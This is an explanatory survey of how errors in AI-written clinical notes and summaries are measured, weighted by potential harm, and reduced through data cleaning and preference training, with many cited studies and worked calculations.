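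Two scribes recorded a withdrawn thumb splint as applied. This did not fit any published category, but in this report's terms it is a contradiction. It accounts for 11 of the 618 upheld errors, though all 11 came from one consultation and probably represent two distinct errors.

The audit also provides a rare count of internal contradictions. One pass flagged 341 possible cases of a note contradicting itself, and the panel upheld 26, so at most 26 of the 565 notes had a confirmed internal contradiction.

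### The same candidates under two instructions

The panel's instruction was to treat candidates sceptically and reject paraphrases, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inferences, anything clinically immaterial, and any candidate the models were unsure about.

To see how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidates, again. They kept the evidence and settings the same, but the new instruction described an informal check before signing. The model was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if the error was minor or arguable.

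With the sceptical instruction, the model upheld 121 candidates (9.3%). With the sign-off instruction, it upheld 1,023 (79.0%), including all of the original 121.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, sceptical | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, sceptical | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
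| Full panel, sceptical | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, sign-off | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

A supplier could truthfully report errors in either 28% or 97% of these notes. Even with the same sceptical instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Using a panel instead of Claude Opus 5 alone made almost no difference.

The instruction also affected how the products compared. With the sceptical instruction, the panel upheld 4.5 times as large a share of candidates for Scribe C as for Scribe A. With the sign-off instruction, Scribe B had the highest share, but it was only 1.2 times the lowest.

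A sceptical reviewer rejects some kinds of candidate error much more often than others. In the full audit, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidate dose or measurement errors and 24.6% of candidate fabrications, but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can easily check a dose but has to judge whether omitted content was important enough to include.

This helps to explain why omissions ranked so low. If the panel had upheld candidates from the omission pass as often as those for fabricated content, it would have accepted about 315 of them (24.6% of 1,284), not 78. Omissions would then have been the largest class:

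(143 − 78 + 315) / (618 − 78 + 315) ≈ 44%

The figure was also lower because of the panel's rule that a fact counts as present wherever it appears in the note. Another model pass checked 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed 10 of the rejections to this rule.

### What the clinicians could and could not settle

A physician co-author reviewed 30 candidates without knowing the panel's verdicts, and accepted 20 of the 21 that the panel had upheld and all nine that it had rejected. A clinician with no other involvement in the study then reviewed 16 different candidates, 12 upheld and four rejected, and accepted every one.

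These reviews suggest that few of the upheld errors are false alarms. They also seem to favor the sign-off standard, since the clinicians accepted all 13 rejected candidates, although these were not typical rejections because the panel had rated them as highly important. The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 candidates they saw, none of which was a decoy. This may be because nearly all the candidates were real errors, or because clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

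The same physician author separately reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected. This time the physician agreed with eight of the rejections and gave no verdict on the other two.

A larger group of clinicians might not settle the question either. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper (2026) had 31 clinicians in Belgium judge the same 30 summaries of discharge letters. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.20 for missing information and 0.24 for hallucinations, partly because of ambiguous wording such as a request to show "temporary medication". Reviewers who disagree about individual errors can still show which type is more common, as these clinicians did by reporting missing information five times as often as hallucinations (15.6% of answers against 3.1%).

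Clinicians working without help may also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by another vendor in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

### Why other audits find mostly omissions

Biro and colleagues had medical residents read the doctor's part in scripted visits while a scribe listened, then check the draft notes for errors. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated visits and graded its notes against lists of key facts. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of the same 14 visits to five scribes and graded their notes against the same lists.

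| Audit | What wrote the notes | How reviewers identified errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Commercial scribe A | Residents checked notes on visits they had acted out | 83% |
| Biro and colleagues | Commercial scribe B | The same | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | Clinicians used lists of key facts | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Raters used the same lists | 86.3% |
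| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes | A sceptical panel of models reviewed candidates | 23.1% |

Part of the variation comes from the products. The two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested made similar numbers of errors (66 and 61) on the same scripts, but the share of errors that were omissions differed by 29 percentage points, partly because scribe B produced 15 pieces of irrelevant or misplaced text and scribe A only four. Different residents checked different notes, so differences in how they reviewed could also explain some of the gap. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, only Scribe A tended to omit a diagnosis that the doctor had stated, and it did so in both of its formats, which suggests a problem with the product's design.

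The answer key also affects which errors reviewers find, because a list of key facts exposes omissions more readily than inventions. Kernberg and colleagues also counted additions, which made up only 10.5% of the errors.

The task and the input can also change which error is most common. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports a test on 100 simulated medication histories in which some details were visible on camera. The scribe made 46 errors with video, 10 of them omissions, and 358 omissions with sound alone. Many of the omitted facts may never have been spoken, and a reviewer with only a transcript would not have counted those as omissions.

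Chart review is a different task again. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* includes physicians' comments on 147 summaries, which identified 46 omissions and five hallucinations. Much of that gap could come from the product, which ran a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including the summary. The physicians complained about that limit in 27 cases. The comments also record only what ten physicians noticed, so they do not give an error rate. The example of a wrong heart-valve diagnosis is uncertain too. According to the paper's discussion, the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", but according to the physician's comment, it changed "severe" to "moderate".

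Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare the share of notes affected instead of the share of errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reported an omission in 18% of 356 draft notes from their own clinics. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The similarity may be partly luck, because the physicians used a different standard, counting as an omission anything missing that they would have included themselves. They also reported hallucinations in 11.5% of notes and misattributed or otherwise inaccurate details from the visit in 9.3%. Depending on the overlap, between 11.5% and 20.8% of notes had at least one of these two problems, so false content may have been about as widespread as omissions.

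Omissions are probably still the most common error in clinical summaries. They rank first in audits that used different products and reviewers, and the sceptical panel's figure for them was low largely because it rarely upheld them. But their exact share of errors depends too much on the product and the method to apply to another hospital.

### Physicians' own notes

None of those figures shows whether AI notes are worse than the ones they would replace. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. Two models used the earlier notes to draft the record of a senior doctor's first ward round. Three senior emergency physicians then checked the drafts and the doctor's actual record against those notes, without knowing the source of each.

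| Average errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The models omitted more than twice as much as the physicians and fabricated at a similar rate. The study counted claims that contradict the earlier notes as fabrications, so it cannot give separate rates for invented and contradictory content. The comparison may be unfair to the physicians, because a senior doctor who had seen the patient could add a true observation missing from the earlier notes, and the reviewers might have marked it as a fabrication. But some physician errors were clearly real, such as recording blood-pressure drugs that the patient had not received.

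DeepSeek's records had the most errors but also the highest overall quality score, 24.14 out of 25, compared with 23.86 for the physicians' records. The reviewers particularly liked its discussion of alternative diagnoses and the patient's outlook. A hospital that looked only at the quality score would not have known about the extra omissions.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who did not know the source gave GPT-4o's summaries a median of 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' summaries 5. Median correctness was 5 for both types of summary, with no significant difference. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. With so many scores at the top of the scale,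 small differences in correctness could easily be missed.

Some comparisons find similar rates of invention in AI and physicians' notes, but Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own study in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Because physicians' notes can also contain hallucinations, a hospital should measure its doctors' notes by the same method before it decides that a scribe's rate is too high.

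### What an error rate has to report

NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but its guidance sets no standard for measuring that rate, according to Fox and colleagues. Researchers have not agreed on a standard either. None of the studies in the review *Validating Digital Scribes* (2026) used an established, published validation framework. Readers therefore need at least four details to interpret a rate, and the last column gives them for the 31.3% figure.

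| Detail | What to report | For the 31.3% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whether the rate is per note, sentence, claim or key fact | Share of notes with at least one upheld error |
| Answer key | What the reviewers compared the note with, and whether a fact counts if it is in the wrong section | The transcript; a fact counts wherever it appears in the note |
| Strictness | How reviewers treated inferences, minor errors and doubtful cases, preferably with the exact instruction | They rejected a candidate if the note was at all defensible |
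| Reviewer | Which people or models decided, and how often they agreed | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which agreed on 86.2% of candidates; GPT-5.4 decided the rest |

It is easy to overlook how strict the reviewers were when reading an error rate. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but missing information counted as a defect only if it was major or critical. A report should also list the types of error that reviewers did not look for. Fox and colleagues did not search for wrong medical codes or stigmatizing language, so their results cannot show that the notes were free of either.

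A hospital choosing between scribes can avoid many of these problems by testing them on the same consultations with the same reviewers and instructions. Composo benefits from hospitals' interest in testing, but it has released the audit's prompts and code for free, and the model calls for all 565 notes cost about $530. A small test may not be enough, though, because the sample of 115 notes put the error rate between 20.5% and 36.6%, a range too wide to separate two products whose true rates differ by ten points.

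## Weighting errors by the harm they could do

An error count gives the same weight to leaving out a patient's walking frame and to falsely stating that warfarin was continued. A hospital deciding which errors to fix first, or which of two summarizers to buy, also needs to know how much harm each error could do. The legal and meeting evaluations do not weight errors by their consequences, and medical ones seldom do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarization, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

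There are four main ways to add this information, shown here for the warfarin error.

| Method | What it would record for "warfarin continued" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Major or minor label | Major, because the error could change her treatment | A fatal error and one that leads to an unnecessary blood test can both be major |
| Harm scale | A score such as 6 out of 7 | The score gives the size of the possible harm, not its probability |
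| Risk matrix | A rating that combines how often the error occurs with how bad the result could be | The categories are broad |
| Effect on a later decision | Whether someone using the summary would keep her on the drug | It covers only the decision tested |

### Major errors per sentence and per note

Asgari and colleagues labelled errors as major or minor. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. They tried 18 configurations, mostly different prompts and workflows for GPT-4, on 25 consultations each. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

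| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) |
| Rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 1,000 sentences | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The rates per 1,000 sentences make hallucinations look like the slightly bigger problem:

84 / 12,999 × 1,000 = 6.5 major hallucinations per 1,000 note sentences

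286 / 49,590 × 1,000 = 5.8 major omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences

But these rates, like the overall ones, can't be ranked against each other, because the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes. Per note, there were 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm than omissions, because a larger share of them were major. This is true of a single error picked at random, but the average note had more major omissions than major hallucinations, so hallucinations don't necessarily do more harm overall. The ratio of major omissions to major hallucinations may be lower than 3.4 to 1, because one missing fact can take up several transcript sentences, such as a question and its answer.

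The totals also do not describe any one product. Two of the 18 configurations produced 108 of the 286 major omissions, and clinicians wrote the notes in another. The two best configurations differed in the kind of error they made. Over 25 notes each, one made 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other made 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. If a major hallucination counts *w* times as much as a major omission, the first is better only when

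w + 10 < 2w, or w > 10

Few hospitals would put the weight that high, so most should choose the second. Calculating how extreme the weight would have to be to change the decision is often more useful than arguing about its exact value.

Of the 191 hallucinations, 56 (29%) were "negations", contradictions in which the note denied something said in the consultation. Asgari and colleagues found them the most worrying type because they mostly appeared in the plan, where a reader without the transcript may struggle to tell what is true.

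### Risk matrices

The same paper goes further than two labels by borrowing a risk matrix from the safety rules for medical devices. Reviewers put each type of error into one of five levels of likelihood and one of five levels of consequence, and a grid converts the pair into a risk rating. The consequence depends on both the injury and the number of patients. The death of one patient is "major" and the death of several is "catastrophic". ("Major" here is far more serious than in the two-label scheme, where it covers any change in diagnosis or treatment.)

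Counting patients makes sense for software, because a faulty prompt can repeat the same mistake in every note. But the likelihood levels are crude. "Medium" runs from 10% to 60%, so a developer could cut an error from 14 notes in 25 to 3 in 25 without changing its rating. Likelihood here means how often the error appears in a draft, which may be much higher than how often it reaches a patient.

### Harm scores for emergency summaries

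A harm scale gives finer distinctions. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Pairs of emergency medicine residents looked for errors. A senior physician then scored each error on a scale adapted from one by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality:

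- 0: no potential for harm
- 1: distress or inconvenience
- 2: additional treatment
- 3: temporary harm
- 4: permanent harm
- 5: lifelong injury or disfigurement
- 6: severe permanent harm
- 7: death

The study separates all three kinds of error. Its "inaccuracies" correspond to contradictions because they conflict with the doctor's note, and its "hallucinations" correspond to fabrications because the note has no correct value for them. The error counts below are sums of the paper's detailed categories, and total harm is the count multiplied by the mean score.

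| | Summaries affected | Errors | Mean harm (0–7) | Total harm | Where most errors were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 10% | 10 | 0.70 | 7 | Plan |
| Hallucinations | 42% | 48 | 0.42 | 20 | Plan and other events |
| Omissions | 47% | 64 | 0.67 | 43 | Physical examination, then history of the complaint |

The mean harm score across all errors was 0.57, below the score for inconvenience. Omissions accounted for about 61% of the total harm. They were only slightly more widespread than hallucinations, but they were more numerous and scored higher on average.

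A doctor with little time for review could look for different errors in different sections, based on where they occurred. They could check the plan for things nobody arranged, such as an invented appointment with a specialist, and compare the examination section with their own findings to catch omissions. The examination section was missing something in 20% of the summaries.

Only three errors scored 4 or more. The worst, at 6, was a statement that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions that scored 4. One summary left out that staff had called a stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

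The stroke error alone makes up about 30% of the total harm from hallucinations. Without it, their mean harm score would fall from 0.42 to 0.30. The error was also partly due to the study's design. The researchers used records with identifying details blacked out, which had also removed some of the diagnosis, and GPT-4 invented the missing part. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations arose this way, and a hospital using its own complete records should see few like them. The study therefore probably overstates how often GPT-4 would invent things in practice.

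### Harm scores for hospital discharge summaries

Members of the same group used the scale in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which compared summaries written by GPT-4 Turbo and by physicians for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Two hospital doctors checked each summary against the full notes without knowing whether the model or a physician had written it. Multiplying the number of errors of each type per summary by their mean harm gives the harm per summary from that type.

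| | Model: errors × mean harm | Model: harm per summary | Physicians: errors × mean harm | Physicians: harm per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 × 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.65 × 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 × 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.31 × 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Omissions | 1.75 × 1.65 | 2.89 | 0.86 × 1.74 | 1.50 |
| Total | | 3.94 | | 2.44 |

Omissions make up 73% of the model's total harm score and 61% of the physicians'. The typical error was about equally harmful for both (1.35 for the model and 1.34 for physicians), so the model's total is higher because it made more errors. Six of the model's errors scored 4 or more, and five of those were omissions. The physicians made five such errors, all omissions.

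The reviewers also gave each account one overall harm score, which averaged 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for physicians. These scores are much lower than the totals in the table, so the reviewers evidently did not add up the harm from separate errors. They had good reason not to, because the scale only ranks outcomes. Four inconveniences at 1 point each are not necessarily as bad as one permanent injury at 4. A total is useful for showing which type of error contributes most, but a hospital should also report the number of errors that score 4 or more, so that many trivial errors do not obscure the serious ones.

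### Why the studies disagree about severity

Both San Francisco studies gave the average omission a higher harm score than the average hallucination. Asgari and colleagues, however, found that hallucinations were more than twice as likely as omissions to be major. One likely reason is that their reviewers recorded more trivial omissions. They went through every sentence of the transcript and marked an average of 3.8 omitted sentences per note, while the San Francisco reviewers recorded 0.64 omissions per emergency summary and 1.75 per discharge summary.

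Recording more trivial omissions lowers the average severity without making the notes safer. Suppose one reviewer records two omissions that score 4 and 0, and a stricter reviewer records the same two plus three more that score 0. The average falls from 2 to 0.8, but the total is 4 both times. Total severity and the number of serious errors are therefore more reliable for comparison than average severity or the percentage of errors rated major. On those two measures, omissions were the larger problem in all three studies, though the margin was narrow in the emergency summaries for errors that scored 4 or more.

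The type of error is a poor guide to the severity of any one case. *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (2023) traced potential harm mainly to misinterpretation and missing content. But its experts judged that one summary's error, giving the wrong number of trials in a study, would harm nobody.

### Weighting a fact by its effect on a diagnosis

Clinicians' harm scores are slow to collect. MED-OMIT, the method by Schumacher and colleagues, has a model estimate how much a missing fact would matter to a doctor working out what is wrong with the patient. It covers the part of a clinical note that describes the patient's history and symptoms:

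1. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation between doctor and patient.
2. It lists up to ten possible diagnoses and how likely each one is.
3. It compares the facts with the summary and marks a fact as omitted if any part of it is missing.
4. It sorts the facts by how much the list of diagnoses depends on them. A critical fact has a weight of 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.
5. For each diagnosis, it groups the facts that point to the same underlying process. Each fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*.
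6. The weight of an omitted fact is the higher of its importance and uniqueness scores. The summary's score is the sum of these weights.

The fifth step protects rare clues by giving each fact a uniqueness score. If fever, headache and chills all point to inflammation, each scores 1/3, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation with one of them missing. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that points to a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1, even though a general ranking would put it near the bottom.

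In one example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure is tired and dizzy. GPT-4's summary leaves out her low hemoglobin (weight 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), a trip to Vermont (0.1), two cheeseburgers (0.1) and the fact that she is not short of breath (0.1), for a total of 1.8. The weight for the missing detail about her breathing looks low for someone with heart failure and swollen legs. The weight for hemoglobin is questionable too, because the summary instructions excluded laboratory results, so GPT-4 may have lost the most points for following them.

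Three doctors checked 330 facts and agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance ratings. The agreement on importance is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's rating before they gave their own. On a separate set of 51 facts, all three doctors gave the same importance rating 78.4% of the time.

Schumacher and colleagues tested eight models and got the same ranking whether they counted omissions or added up the omissions' weights. GPT-4 averaged 3.7 omissions with a total weight of 2.4, and Llama 2 70B averaged 9.8 with a total of 6.5, so the average omission weighed about 0.65 for both. The other models were close to that. Weights like these are more useful for deciding which summaries a doctor should check first than for choosing a model.

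MED-OMIT also does not account for facts that matter for reasons other than diagnosis. A penicillin allergy does not help to explain a cough, so it would probably get a weight of 0.1, although leaving it out could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. In the hospital stay example, the repeat chest scan, the blood count and the walking frame would probably all get 0.1 too. A developer could fix this by adding other decisions to the simulation, such as what to prescribe and when to see the patient again. The method would still need a separate part to weigh fabrications and contradictions.

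It also relies on GPT-4 to estimate how much the diagnoses depend on a fact. It does not measure the effect directly by removing the fact and generating the diagnoses again. Boll and colleagues' heart-failure test came closer to a direct measurement, because it compared predictions made from full notes with predictions from summaries.

### The chance that nobody notices

An error does less harm if somebody corrects it in time. Expected harm takes this into account:

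expected harm = rate × severity × chance that nobody notices

If 5% of summaries contain an error with a severity of 4 that readers miss 70% of the time, the expected harm from that error is 0.05 × 4 × 0.7 = 0.14 points per summary. An error with a severity of 2 that appears in 20% of summaries, but that readers miss only 25% of the time, has an expected harm of 0.20 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the rarer error deserves attention first.

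The last factor, the chance that a reviewer misses the error, is the hardest to estimate. In a 2025 simulation led by Biro, separate from the scribe study, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits. It also reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, which puts the chance of missing a given error at about 65% to 75%. All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply that still contained an error (Medical Economics, *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*), though 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

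These were short replies to made-up patients, so the figures are only a rough guide to summaries. A doctor who has just treated someone might notice a false statement more easily, but omissions in a long chart could be harder to spot. In the test of CARE, clinicians looking for missing content without flags found only about half of the omissions.

### Two summaries of the same hospital stay

Imagine two new summaries of the woman with the stomach bleed. Summary A has no false claims but omits the repeat chest scan, the blood count and the walking frame. Summary B includes all three but has two false claims, "warfarin continued" and a penicillin allergy. B has fewer errors (two against three) and a slightly higher F1 score (0.86 against 0.82).

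The severities and probabilities below are invented. In one case, a hospital doctor checks the draft before it goes to the family doctor. In the other, it goes out unread. A's three errors and B's two are all present, so each has a rate of 1.

| | Severity | Chance nobody notices, draft checked | Expected harm | Chance nobody notices, draft unread | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary A** | | | | | |
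| No repeat chest scan | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| No blood count | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| No walking frame | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total for A | | | **3.9** | | **5.7** |
| **Summary B** | | | | | |
| "Warfarin continued" | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Penicillin allergy | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Total for B | | | **2.0** | | **6.6** |

B is safer if the hospital doctor checks the draft, because that doctor probably remembers stopping the warfarin but could easily forget a scan that is three months away. A is safer if nobody checks the draft, because the family doctor already has warfarin on file and would have little reason to question "continued".

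Most hospitals will be somewhere in between. If a share *p* of drafts goes out unread, the two summaries are equally harmful when

3.9 + 1.8p = 2.0 + 4.6p, which gives p ≈ 0.68

With these numbers, B is better unless more than about two thirds of drafts go out unread. A hospital could estimate *p* from its logs, for example from how long doctors keep a draft open before signing it. It should also try other severity scores, since the result depends on treating a score of 6 as three times as bad as a score of 2.

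### How reliable harm scores are

Reviewers disagree about severity as well as about what counts as an error. In the consultation benchmark by Fox and colleagues, two models hardly agreed on severity until the researchers wrote definitions for each grade. The harm scale has definitions, but some overlap. Levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong injury, for example. In the emergency study, one physician gave all the scores, so nobody knows how much another physician's would have differed. The discharge study had two reviewers for each stay and averaged their scores when both found the same error. According to its preprint, health professionals interpret the scale's units differently, so the half-point gap in overall harm between the model and the physicians may mean little in practice.

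The scale also measures how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is. "Warfarin continued" could kill a woman with a bleeding ulcer, but a pharmacist might question the prescription, or she might take the drug for a week without bleeding again. The missed chest scan would do no harm if the nodule turned out to be a scar. A fuller calculation would multiply expected harm by the chance that an unnoticed error injures the patient, but none of these studies estimated that chance.

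None of them followed patients to see what happened either, so they cannot show whether errors with high scores cause more injuries than errors with low ones. A simulation could instead test whether errors change clinicians' decisions. Researchers would give clinicians the same case with a correct summary, one with a false claim or one with a fact missing, and record what they prescribed and which tests they ordered. The planted-error study was similar, but its physicians were approving replies rather than choosing treatment.

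Real use offers another source of evidence. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* describes a hospital unit where, from August 2025, 11 physicians received AI-written discharge summaries of their patients by email every morning, and reports lower burnout scores among them. A unit like this could save each draft with the version the doctor signed to show which errors doctors corrected. Reviewers could then check the signed versions against the charts for remaining errors, and follow those patients for missed tests, wrong prescriptions and return visits.

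## Training a model not to invent

Checkers find errors after a model has written a summary. A developer can also change the summarizer itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a particular task. The simplest training signals reward a summary only for being supported by the record, because a program can estimate this by comparing the two, without deciding which facts matter.

Training a model not to invent risks teaching it to say less, since even a one-line summary can be fully supported by the record. A drop in fabrications therefore means little without a measure of coverage, which several studies lack.

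### Cleaning the examples

Fine-tuning often trains a model to make human-written summaries more probable given their source texts. Suppose a doctor's summary mentions an allergy that the patient described in person but nobody entered in the chart. Including it helps the reader, but it also trains the model to produce a summary with an allergy that the chart lacks. After enough such examples, the model may start inventing allergies.

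*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether removing unsupported facts from example summaries helps. Two medical students checked 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients against the brief hospital course for each stay. They marked 286 hallucinations, mostly unsupported facts. Many of these facts may have been true, since the doctors knew more than the hospital course contained. The researchers removed or replaced the marked content, then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on either the original or the cleaned summaries. Instead of fine-tuning GPT-4, they gave it five examples in its prompt. Each version summarized the same 20 hospital stays.

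| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

With the cleaned examples, Llama's hallucinations fell by 40%, and its summaries were no shorter and kept the key facts. The improvement came from unsupported facts, such as invented medical conditions, which fell from 16 to 7. Contradictions did not fall, as Llama made three with the original examples and four with the cleaned ones. Cleaning also did not reduce omissions, which were already more common than hallucinations.

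GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with five cleaned ones, so a developer whose model already summarizes well might gain as much by dropping poor examples as by cleaning them. All these differences are imprecise because there were only 20 summaries per version.

Cleaning by hand is slow, so Roit, Ferret and colleagues tried an automatic filter on BBC news summaries (*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, 2023). They used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to discard summaries that the article did not support. The filter kept 60% of the training set. Human raters judged 31.3% of the resulting model's summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3% without the filter, a difference that could be due to chance. The share rated as containing the important information stayed at about 61%.

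The filter was probably too lenient. The raters judged only 23.6% of the human-written summaries they checked to be fully supported. If the training set was similar, at least 36 of every 60 summaries that passed the filter still contained something unsupported.

### Learning from pairs of summaries

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of summaries of the same record, one marked as better. For the hospital stay, a pair might be:

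- **Preferred:** "Her stomach bled on day 4. She went home on omeprazole."
- **Rejected:** "Her stomach bled on day 4. She went home on omeprazole. She is allergic to penicillin."

DPO keeps a fixed copy of the original model and compares the probabilities that the two models give each summary:

margin = β × [ln(new / old probability of the preferred summary) − ln(new / old probability of the rejected summary)]

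loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−margin)))

The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Before training, the model is identical to its starting point, so the margin is 0 and the loss, which training aims to reduce, is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one. The margin becomes 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41.

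The formula doesn't identify the allergy as the problem, so the model could also learn to write shorter summaries. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe this risk for question answering in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Answers without false statements tend to be shorter, so DPO can train a model to write shorter answers. They therefore used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by about 10% or less.

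In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) made their pairs by damaging good summaries of news articles. A program replaced names and other details with false ones, and a model rewrote at least one sentence to include an unsupported claim. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. GPT-4o then estimated how well supported each model's summaries were and rated their completeness from 1 to 5. In the table, "fine-tuned" means trained on the good summaries alone.

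| Parameters | Support: original | Support: fine-tuned | Support: DPO | Completeness: original | Completeness: fine-tuned | Completeness: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.54 | 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 3.80 |

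DPO raised support without a clear loss of completeness, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning on support only in the two smaller models. Even that gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the smallest model's original support as 0.74. The completeness rating is also a weak test of omissions, since LLM judges often fail to notice when a single fact is missing.

The smallest model did best when the rejected summaries were altered only subtly. Its support reached 0.77 when they had false details and one rewritten sentence, but only 0.71 when at least half the sentences were rewritten. Lakara and colleagues think that larger changes teach the model about style at the expense of facts.

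Other researchers let the summarizer write both summaries in each pair. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, always treated the beam search summary as better than a randomly sampled one. Beam search, which looks for the most probable wording, is more faithful on average, but not in every pair.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) generated pairs of similar summaries and scored each summary with two automatic measures, one based on similarity of meaning and one on entailment. They kept a pair only if both measures preferred the same summary, which excluded 27% to 37% of pairs.

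The researchers scored the results out of 100 with AlignScore, a third automatic measure of support. On BBC news, the older model BART rose from 61.9 to 86.6. It reached only 62.0 when trained on nearly identical pairs in which the top beam-search output was always labelled as the better one, so accurate labels mattered a great deal. Newer models had less room to improve. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 82.5 to 83.2.

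Ye and colleagues did not measure omissions, and their method may have increased them. ChatGPT preferred the summaries from before preference training in seven of eight comparisons of overall quality, mainly because they had more details. The researchers call some of the lost details unnecessary, but nobody checked them against a list of important facts. Choi and colleagues did not measure omissions either, so it is unknown how their method affects them.

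### Rewarding support directly

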